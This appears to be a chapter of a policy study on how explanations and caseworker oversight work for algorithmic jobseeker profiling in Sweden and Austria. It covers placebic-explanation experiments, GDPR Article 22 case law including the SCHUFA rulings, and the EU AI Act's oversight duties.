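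### Experiments with empty explanations

In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the person asking claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

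Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

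| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were so small that, if empty explanations made no difference, a gap as large as four salads to none would still turn up by chance about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised the best result to anyone who followed the recommendation. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the meaningless "because". Later research on explanations and trust has had mixed results, and some studies found no link.

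The first row of the table is the most relevant to job centres. People who had learned nothing about the algorithm felt they understood it. If caseworkers react the same way, a service can't find out whether its explanations work by asking staff whether the explanations make sense.

### Ten factors for the caseworker, four for the jobseeker

In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Alexander Berman analyses the wording of the Swedish explanations. They come from the first version of the private providers' programme, Prepare and Match, which ran from 2020 to April 2023.

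Caseworkers saw the tool's recommendation and ten ranked factors. Jobseekers who got a place received a letter that named four. Software generated the reasons from a template, and the service told caseworkers not to change them. One letter said the service had used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market", and listed the person's time unemployed, unemployment history, city of residence and working time as the main factors. Jobseekers who did not get a place received written reasons only if they asked.

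The caseworkers received their list in time for it to affect the decision, but they may not have learned much from it. One caseworker complained that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". Even a caseworker who found an error in a refusal needed approval to correct it.

The letter described the real reasons poorly. It always listed time unemployed first, although this factor's effect on the recommendation shrank the longer a person had been out of work. For someone who had been unemployed for years, the other characteristics probably mattered more. LIME, whose results can vary between runs, ranked the remaining factors by their influence on the estimated chance of finding work. But the recommendation also depended on time unemployed and on the thresholds, so a factor could strongly affect the estimate without changing the recommendation.

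The letter did not mention the thresholds. The service set them partly to meet volume goals, which depended on its budget, and sometimes adjusted them. If it tightened them, a jobseeker could miss out on a place even though nothing about their situation or prospects had changed.

Nobody has tried replacing the factors in these letters with random ones, but few jobseekers would be likely to notice. The letters listed each factor without its value or direction, so "level of education" could have replaced "city of residence" without looking odd. It is harder to judge whether caseworkers would notice random factors in their list. Ten factors picked at random from the tool's 26 inputs would share about four with the real list, so a caseworker might not notice either.

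### A reason that counted the other way

Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks. The tool estimates a 40% chance of finding work within six months. After so short a time, that is high enough to class the person as too close to the job market, so they don't get a place.

The person's age has lowered the estimate considerably. Suppose an otherwise identical 35-year-old would have a 55% chance. Age would then be one of the most influential factors, and the template would include it without showing whether it raised or lowered the estimate. The letter would list age among the reasons for considering this person close to the job market, even though age had lowered their estimate.

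The jobseeker might conclude that the service thinks 50 is a good age to look for work. Or they might think it turned them down for being too old and complain of age discrimination, even though their age had counted in favour of more support.

The short time unemployed, together with the threshold, put this person in the "too near" category. Under the thresholds of late 2022, the 50-year-old and the 35-year-old would both have missed out. Berman suggests that an accurate letter would explain that age increased the distance to the job market but the short time unemployed reduced it. It could also tell the jobseeker that the answer might change if they were still out of work some months later.

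Berman did not ask jobseekers how they read the letters, so it is unclear how often such misunderstandings occurred. But the letter does not match the calculation, however people read it.

### Different reasons for different readers

The Swedish Public Employment Service also explained its tool to the public and to the government. An earlier web page, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, told jobseekers that the aim was "the best possible support". A newer one, *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*, describes the tool's recommendation as one part of assessing which support suits the person best. Both pages list the data the tool uses, but neither mentions volume goals or payments to providers.

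In its final report to the government on a reform of its services, Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) gave a further reason for choosing participants carefully. Providers earn most of their money from results, so they need enough participants who are likely to find work or start studying to cover the cost of those who need more help. *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling* (Helgesson, 2024), a presentation by one of the service's analysts, explains that the profiling tool helps find jobseekers in the middle of the range and also determines what providers are paid.

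These explanations can all be true. But a jobseeker who learns that they are "too far away" from the job market may conclude that the programme would not help them. They have no way of knowing that the limit also protects the programme's finances.

In cases that did not involve profiling letters, the service kept two versions of the same decision, one internal and one for the jobseeker. When Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO), who supervises public authorities, asked for documents, the service handed over the internal version. JO (2026), in *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik*, found that this had led the ombudsman to make potentially misleading statements about what jobseekers had been told. These cases show that an official reviewer can check an explanation that the person concerned never received.

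### What has changed since April 2023

The replacement model includes time unemployed, so the service no longer has to combine the estimate with a separate measure of it. Caseworkers who find an error in a refusal can now correct it themselves, which makes it more likely that an explanation could change the decision. Arbetsförmedlingen's report does not mention the four-factor letter, so it is unclear whether Berman's findings about the letter describe current practice.

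JO (2026), in *Arbetsförmedlingen får allvarligt kritik*, criticised the service because its case-management systems still limited written reasons to between 400 and 2,000 characters. In the case that prompted the criticism, the service had ended a man's place on another programme. The reasons did not fit, so the service wrote only "sent separately" in the decision. The post returned the letter containing the decision and the reasons, and his digital mailbox received only the decision. He got the reasons a month late, after contacting the service himself.

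When caseworkers decided to remove someone from the register, they had to choose one of eight preset reasons, though they could add their own text. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen warned in *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings in the design* (2025) that such a system could produce misleading or inaccurate reasons. Even a caseworker who knows exactly why she made a decision may be unable to give the full reason.

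### Quiet acceptance in France

A tool can gain acceptance before anyone explains a score. In *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool*, Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi (2024) used interviews and written sources to study the winding history of statistical profiling in the French employment service, including how it became acceptable inside the organisation before it reached the advisers who meet jobseekers.

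Even a tool that has passed every check needs people to accept it, so gaining acceptance is not the same as legitimation in the narrower sense used here. But the study suggests that the four tests can miss an adviser's existing view of the tool, because they examine one explanation at a time. She may already regard the tool as settled policy when she sees her first score, and a bad explanation might then do little to shake her confidence in it.

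The people who approve a tool may not be able to check it either. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (de Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson, 2024) found that managers at the Swedish service lacked a comprehensive technical understanding of the neural network, and that pressure to be efficient often outweighed ethical considerations and the involvement of jobseekers. If managers can't judge whether a factor list is accurate, its presence on the screen isn't evidence that it is.

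### Who takes the blame

Software wrote the reasons in each Swedish letter, and the caseworker who signed it was not supposed to change any of the wording. Because the letter carried her signature and the reasons referred to "our assessment", a jobseeker would reasonably have thought that she had weighed up the case and written the text herself.

Critics of nominal human review often argue that it shifts blame onto caseworkers. Developers choose the model and managers set the thresholds, but the decision carries a caseworker's name. When it turns out badly, she receives the complaint, and the people who designed the system escape attention. Critics sometimes call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes a similar argument about oversight rules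 in general.

The criticism fits only some of the Swedish decisions. In 2022 caseworkers rejected most recommendations for Prepare and Match, so they had real control over those decisions and it is fair to hold them responsible. But they could not, on their own, give someone a place against the tool's advice. A caseworker who had to tell a jobseeker about such a refusal was closer to a nominal reviewer, because she couldn't change the outcome.

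It is not known whether Swedish caseworkers took the blame for such refusals. A tool can also protect the person who follows it from blame, as seems to happen with American bail judges. Both effects could occur in the same case. A supervisor who knows about the tool may excuse the caseworker for following it, while the jobseeker, who sees only the caseworker's name, may blame her.

### Reasons as grounds for appeal

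Explanations can be useful even if caseworkers learn nothing from them, because jobseekers can use them to appeal. Jobseekers know their own history and have a strong interest in finding mistakes. An explanation given after the decision can still lead to a better outcome if an appeal can reverse that decision.

Berman contrasts the employment service's letters with a sample decision in which the Swedish Social Insurance Agency reduces a person's disability compensation. The agency cites the rule that half compensation requires the ability to work to have fallen by at least half, and the fact that the person has worked 24 hours a week for over three months. The person can reply that the hours are wrong or do not reflect how much work they can manage. They can also see that working half-time or less might have led to a different decision.

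A jobseeker whose letter lists "city of residence" can't tell which city the service has on record, whether living there raised or lowered the estimate, or whether moving would help. Elena could have corrected a statement that she had worked throughout the past six months, but she could not have known from the words "employment history" that anything was wrong.

The Swedish service also automatically sent reasons to people who had got a place, the group least likely to appeal. People it had turned down had to know they could ask for reasons and then find something in them to dispute. A service that defends its explanations as grounds for appeal should be able to show how many people used them to appeal and how often those appeals changed the decision.

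### The value of giving reasons in public

Another defence is that a public authority owes people reasons whether or not they appeal. Someone who has lost support has an interest in understanding why, and voters can't debate a policy they don't know about. On this view, a letter can be worthwhile even if it never changes a decision.

According to JO, reasons can either convince a person that a decision is correct or give them grounds to ask for a review. Convincing someone of a correct decision is fine, but reasons are a problem if they would be just as convincing when the decision was wrong. The Swedish letter was open to this objection because the words "unemployment history" would have been the same even if there had been an error in the person's work history.

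JO adds that the duty to give reasons helps ensure that authorities examine cases objectively and consistently. A caseworker who has to write down her reasons may notice that one of them is weak and change her mind. She loses that opportunity when software writes the reasons for her.

The public-justification argument is strongest for the decisions the letters left out, about how many places the service should pay for and who should miss out when money is short. Voters could debate those decisions, but a list of personal characteristics gives them little to discuss.

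### What a better letter could fix

Berman proposes a new text explaining that a statistical tool estimates the person's need for support from many factors, and that this estimate and the "current enrolment criteria" place people in one of three categories. The text then gives the person's category and ends with the caseworker's statement "I agree with this assessment." Berman intends this version only for cases where the caseworker agrees.

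| Problem with the original letter | Would the new text fix it? |
|---|---|
| It was unclear what the tool did and what the caseworker did | Mostly, if the caseworker has really assessed the case |
| It did not mention the thresholds | Partly; it mentions criteria, but not where they lie or that they depend on volume goals |
| The listed factors could be wrong or count the other way | Yes, because it lists no factors |
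| It gave the jobseeker no facts to dispute | No |
| It did not show what would change the outcome | No |
| People without a place got written reasons only on request | No |

The new letter would no longer suggest to the 50-year-old that their age put them close to the job market, but it also wouldn't mention that their two weeks of unemployment had been the deciding factor. It would be less misleading than the old letter but even less useful for an appeal, because everyone in the same category would get the same text.

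The final sentence could also make the blame problem worse. If the caseworker has four minutes and no way to check the estimate, saying "I agree" only makes her appear more responsible for a decision she did not examine. The sentence is accurate only if she has enough time and information to disagree.

Berman recognises that rewording is not enough and also suggests a simpler model, which would allow more specific reasons. In the service's tests, a linear model was 66% accurate, compared with 68% for the neural network then in use. A combination of a small decision tree and six linear models reached 74%. With a linear model, a letter could state that long unemployment had added five points to the recipient's need for support, looking for part-time work had added two, and a good local labour market had subtracted three.

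The 50-year-old would then see that their age had counted towards more support and their short time unemployed had counted against it. If the letter also gave the recorded facts and the threshold, they could check the register entries and work out whether correcting one would change the outcome. They still could not tell from the points whether Prepare and Match would help them find work, because the model estimates their need for support, not the programme's effect.

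## What the law requires of human oversight

Two EU laws apply when a caseworker checks a risk score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a service that uses scores needs to know how much its caseworkers really decide. The AI Act sets requirements for the design of high-risk tools and for the people who oversee them. Explanations can help a service comply with both laws, but it could comply without finding out whether its caseworkers' overrides improve decisions.

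### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued a ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that made it much harder for an employment service to argue that a caseworker's signature keeps it outside this article.

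In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (English wording from the law firm Michalsons). A bank had refused someone a loan on the basis of a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA would not disclose the weights and said that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of bank practice, in which a low score led to a refusal in almost every case (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

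The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone made the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

A decision of this kind is unlawful, even if nobody complains, unless a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented or legislation allows it. For an employment service, legislation is the realistic option. That legislation must contain safeguards, at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the decision.

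Some decisions are easy to classify as fully automated. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes a company that received an application at 13:25 and rejected it at 13:30, citing the applicant's credit rating. Decisions in job centres are harder to classify, because the caseworker usually talks to the person and may know things that the tool does not. *When is a decision automated* argues that the legal definitions fit poorly with systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

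### What a person can demand to know

People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the CJEU decided what this phrase means in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit assessment. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

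Under the ruling, she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The CJEU's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), says the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would do this. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

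That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The service could write to Elena that she would have been in the high-risk category if the register had not shown six months of recent work. She would see at once that the entry was misleading. The old Swedish letters, which named "unemployment history" without giving its value or the direction of its effect, would probably have failed this test if Article 22 had applied to them.

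It can be hard to establish whether the right to details about a score applies. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four people's requests for more information about their SCHUFA scores. The right depends on whether the score is decisive in a company's decision (Nicolas, 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*). The court sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, 2026, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*). SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, although *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) notes that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

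Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the rulings a dangerous change of course. Three weeks before them, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, had criticised German civil courts for mostly carrying on as before despite the CJEU's judgments. A jobseeker would face a similar difficulty, since only the employment service has the records that show how closely its caseworkers follow the scores. The rule also has the odd consequence that a service may owe jobseekers less explanation under the GDPR if its caseworkers think for themselves than if they don't.

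### The Austrian tool

The longest legal dispute about a jobseeker tool concerned one that the Austrian employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing in 2016. AMS (2019) named the research institute Synthesis Forschung as the method's developer. The tool used regression to estimate a person's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. Its ten inputs were age group, gender, nationality group, education, health limitations, care duties, occupation, work history, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with the service.

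The score sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances of finding work. People with high chances were to find work quickly with little help, while the middle group could get the full range of support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people with low chances could use 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training. The AMS planned for outside organisations to give this group intensive support, which would free its own counsellors' time for the middle group.

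Counsellors had to discuss the result with the jobseeker and record any disagreement. They could change the category, giving reasons, and the software could not change it back. They were trained to look for things the tool left out, such as motivation, debts, housing problems and detailed qualifications. The tool recorded education on only three levels.

The software also gave counsellors detailed reasons for each classification, and every regional office had someone who could check whether a doubtful result was plausible. Managers could see how often counsellors changed categories and could step in if someone routinely accepted them. On paper, the Austrian service had many of the safeguards that Polish caseworkers lacked.

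### From the ban to the 2025 ruling

A pilot began at the end of 2018, and the service planned to make the tool compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing from the planned start date unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority had two main objections. It thought that profiling created new information about people and therefore needed explicit permission in law. It also considered the result an automated decision, because some counsellors might simply adopt the score and their final say rested only on internal guidelines, which it thought nobody outside the service could enforce.

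The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. Its judges read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. The authority had argued that short appointments would lead counsellors to accept scores routinely, but the judges treated this as a question of misuse, separate from whether the tool was lawful.

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set aside the lower court's judgment. It accepted that existing law allowed the employment service to process the data to assess people's chances, but held that the counsellor's final say did not settle whether Article 22 applied, because the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive.

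The SCHUFA case involved a separate company that supplied the score, whereas the Austrian service both calculated the score and used it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same test anyway. This seems right, since an organisation could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting one decision into a calculation and an approval. The judges also found no provision in the employment service's statute permitting automated decisions of this kind. The lower court therefore had to establish what else counsellors considered and how much weight they gave it.

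On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land, the court found the counsellors' involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", citing their training, their authority to depart from the score, the monitoring and the detailed explanations. The data protection authority had submitted expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The judges saw no indication that counsellors would do so despite clear instructions.

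Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, but no later ruling seems to have followed. Eurofound also describes the judgment as supporting continued use of the tool, but the service had deleted all the data and development work in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at around €2.5 million and said the service would not revive the tool.

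### How much influence is decisive

The 2025 judgment relied heavily on what counsellors could do and what the service had told them to do. Those facts are relevant but weak evidence of how counsellors behave. Polish caseworkers could also change a profile but almost never did. The explanations are weak evidence too, because caseworkers in the six-centre experiment who saw reasons on their screens made no better decisions than those who didn't.

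A high rate of agreement would not prove that the score was decisive, because counsellors might have reached the same view independently. A better test compares people just above and just below a threshold, who are nearly alike. If counsellors were really making up their own minds, the difference in outcomes between the two sets of people would be small. The Austrian threshold for the low group was 25%. Suppose 88% of the people who scored 24% ended up in that group, compared with 10% of those who scored 26%. What counsellors learned in the meetings could not easily account for a difference of 78 percentage points, so most of it must come from the algorithm's category.

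In Rambjer's Swedish data, the tool's recommendation made no visible difference at the threshold where caseworkers were free to decide. But when they wanted to give someone job-search assistance against the tool's advice, the committee rule made the recommendation effectively binding. Under the SCHUFA test, the same tool may therefore have made automated decisions about one kind of support but not another.

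The threshold test measures influence only on borderline cases, and no court has said how large a difference would count as decisive. It could still have given the Austrian judges firmer evidence than instructions, and the pilot might have supplied the data.

Explanations could bring a tool within Article 22 by giving its score more influence over decisions. If a persuasive paragraph made caseworkers follow the score more often, as language-model narratives did in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the service might need a law to authorise the tool.

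### Whether the AI Act covers jobseeker profiling

The AI Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's preamble mentions support after the loss of employment, so a tool that determines access to training or intensive counselling probably counts as high-risk. A service could argue, however, that a tool which only sets the order of appointments does not assess eligibility. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people.

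Some tools may fall outside the Act because they do not meet its definition of an AI system. The definition excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it probably excludes the Greek and Catalan points systems. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression. The Austrian tool, which prompted five years of litigation under the GDPR, might have fallen outside the AI Act.

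This gives services a reason to choose simple models, which are also the easiest to explain. But a simple model can sort people as unfairly as a complex one, and caseworkers can follow it just as uncritically. If the rules are meant to protect jobseekers, it makes little sense for the duty of oversight to depend on the statistical method.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which would include jobseeker profiling, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *National Law Review*, July 2026). Under the Act's 2024 text, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then. A profiling tool already in use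 could therefore run for years before these duties protect jobseekers.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented a separate proposal that would amend the GDPR itself. Austria's data protection authority described the proposal in its newsletter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### What the AI Act asks of providers and services

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. An employment service that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The table lists the main duties in the 2024 text.

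| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | How far a factor list helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions covering its accuracy, limits and known risks | Quite far, if it is faithful to the model |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it | It can help with interpretation, but may not reduce automation bias |
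| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; tell people that it is in use | Very little |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain clearly the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Only partly, because it describes the score and not the decision |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the provision closest to the argument for explanations. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could read as requiring that oversight work in practice. But its more specific duties concern what people are enabled to do, so a provider might satisfy them with a list of the factors behind each score, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if caseworkers then missed nearly every error.

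Article 26 deals with obstacles that explanations cannot remove. A caseworker whose manager forbids overrides lacks authority, and one with four minutes per interview arguably lacks the necessary support. The Article's effect will depend heavily on how strictly regulators interpret "support". The Act also presumes that a provider who follows the official technical standards has complied, so the protection for jobseekers depends on what those standards require. A standard that requires only an override button would help them much less than one that requires a test with real users.

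Article 86 partly fills the gap the GDPR leaves. It applies to significant decisions that a service bases on a high-risk system's output, so a jobseeker need not show that the score was decisive, but they must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the other three articles, so it is less certain that jobseekers have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

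An adequate explanation under Article 86 would cover the factors behind the score, the threshold, and the caseworker's part in the decision. If Elena's caseworker had left her in the medium category, the letter could state that the tool estimated her risk at 45%, that the high category began at 50%, and that he had considered her recent work history and seen no reason to change the result. She could then also challenge his reasoning, which a list of factors alone would not let her do.

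### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some, like the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by machines. Others go further. Canadian rules require a human to make the final decision in high-risk cases, and a law in Washington State demands meaningful human review of some uses of facial recognition. Green's objection to all of them has four steps:

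1. Governments may use a controversial algorithm on the condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can catch the algorithm's mistakes and use discretion well.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore creates a false sense of security. It lends legitimacy to flawed tools and shifts responsibility for their errors from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.

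Austria's public employment service won its court case over algorithmic scoring in 2025 because its counsellors had the final decision. The judges did not require proof that the counsellors would make that decision well.

Step 2 leaves out some reasons for involving a human. A jobseeker may value the chance to explain their situation to someone who can respond, even if this does not make the final category more accurate. But policymakers usually present oversight as protection against errors and bias, so it should be judged on whether it provides that protection.

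The evidence for step 3 is strong on average but weaker for particular groups. Most Swedish caseworkers and American bail judges did worse than their tools, but the screeners in Allegheny County declined to follow many miscalculated scores. Since some people can oversee a tool under some conditions, an agency should have to find out whether its own staff can.

Step 4 is the hardest to establish because it assumes that agencies would abandon or improve a bad tool if they could not point to a human overseer. They might instead automate the decision completely, or go back to caseworkers' unaided judgement, which may be worse. Oversight also did not protect the Polish tool for long, since courts and auditors objected to it on other grounds. Even so, an untested safeguard makes it easier to approve a tool, which is a reason to test it.

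### Evidence before approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all. A human overseer could not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. The agency would also have to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

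EU law contains weaker versions of both stages of Green's proposal. Article 27 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe their oversight measures but need not show that the measures work. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decisive score needs a basis in law, which gives legislators a say. But a service can avoid that requirement by persuading a court that its caseworkers decide independently. Green's proposal would also cover the tools those caseworkers use.

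An agency can't fully test oversight before anyone uses the tool, because invented files leave out the conversation with the jobseeker and the pressure from managers. The agency would need a limited pilot with real people, which someone would have to approve with less evidence. A staged procedure could allow a small pilot after a laboratory test and wider use after the pilot.

The proposal could also favour the status quo. Caseworkers without a tool make mistakes and can be prejudiced, yet nobody asks them to prove their effectiveness in advance. If a service had to wait years for proof, some jobseekers would miss out on help that a decent tool would have directed to them. A fair procedure would compare the tool with current practice, not with an ideal decision-maker.

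Public review also has weaknesses. Managers at the Swedish service did not fully understand their own neural network, and members of a parliamentary committee may understand it even less. A long technical report could become another way to make the system look legitimate. Reviewers would have a better chance of judging the system if the agency had to report a few results they could interpret, such as how many errors caseworkers corrected and how many they introduced.

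### What a service could have to measure

The measures below would let a regulator check compliance with a duty of effective oversight. Most use methods that researchers have already tried.

| When | What to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether the factor list is faithful and stable | Repeat the explanation, and check it against what happens when the inputs change |
| Before use | Whether caseworkers catch errors with the explanation | Show invented files containing planted errors, with and without it |
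| During a pilot | Whether overrides improve decisions | Assign jobseekers to caseworkers at random and compare outcomes |
| During a pilot | Whether the explanation adds anything | Show it to a random half of the caseworkers |
| In regular use | How far the score determines decisions | Compare people just above and just below each threshold |
| In regular use | Whether caseworkers have the time and freedom to override | Record interview lengths, and ask them in confidence which categories they left unchanged but thought wrong |
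| In regular use | Whether jobseekers can correct mistakes | Count appeals and successful appeals, including those about false records |

A test with planted errors needs to be fairly large. Suppose caseworkers override 25% of wrong categories without an explanation, and the service wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. By the standard formula, the service needs about 330 judgements of wrong categories for each version of the screen. If each caseworker reads ten files with wrong categories, that requires 33 caseworkers per version, and more in practice because some people are consistently better than others. A large national service could manage this, and smaller ones could share a test if they use the same tool.

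The service must also adjust the results to the tool's real error rate. If the tool's category is wrong in half of the test files, overriding will look more useful than it would with a mostly accurate tool, where caseworkers have far more correct categories to wrongly override.

A regulator would have to decide in advance what should happen after a bad result. If the explanation does not help caseworkers catch errors, the service could change it, or drop it and spend the time checking records with jobseekers. If overrides make decisions worse, the service could try better training, a narrower list of grounds for overriding, or a different tool.
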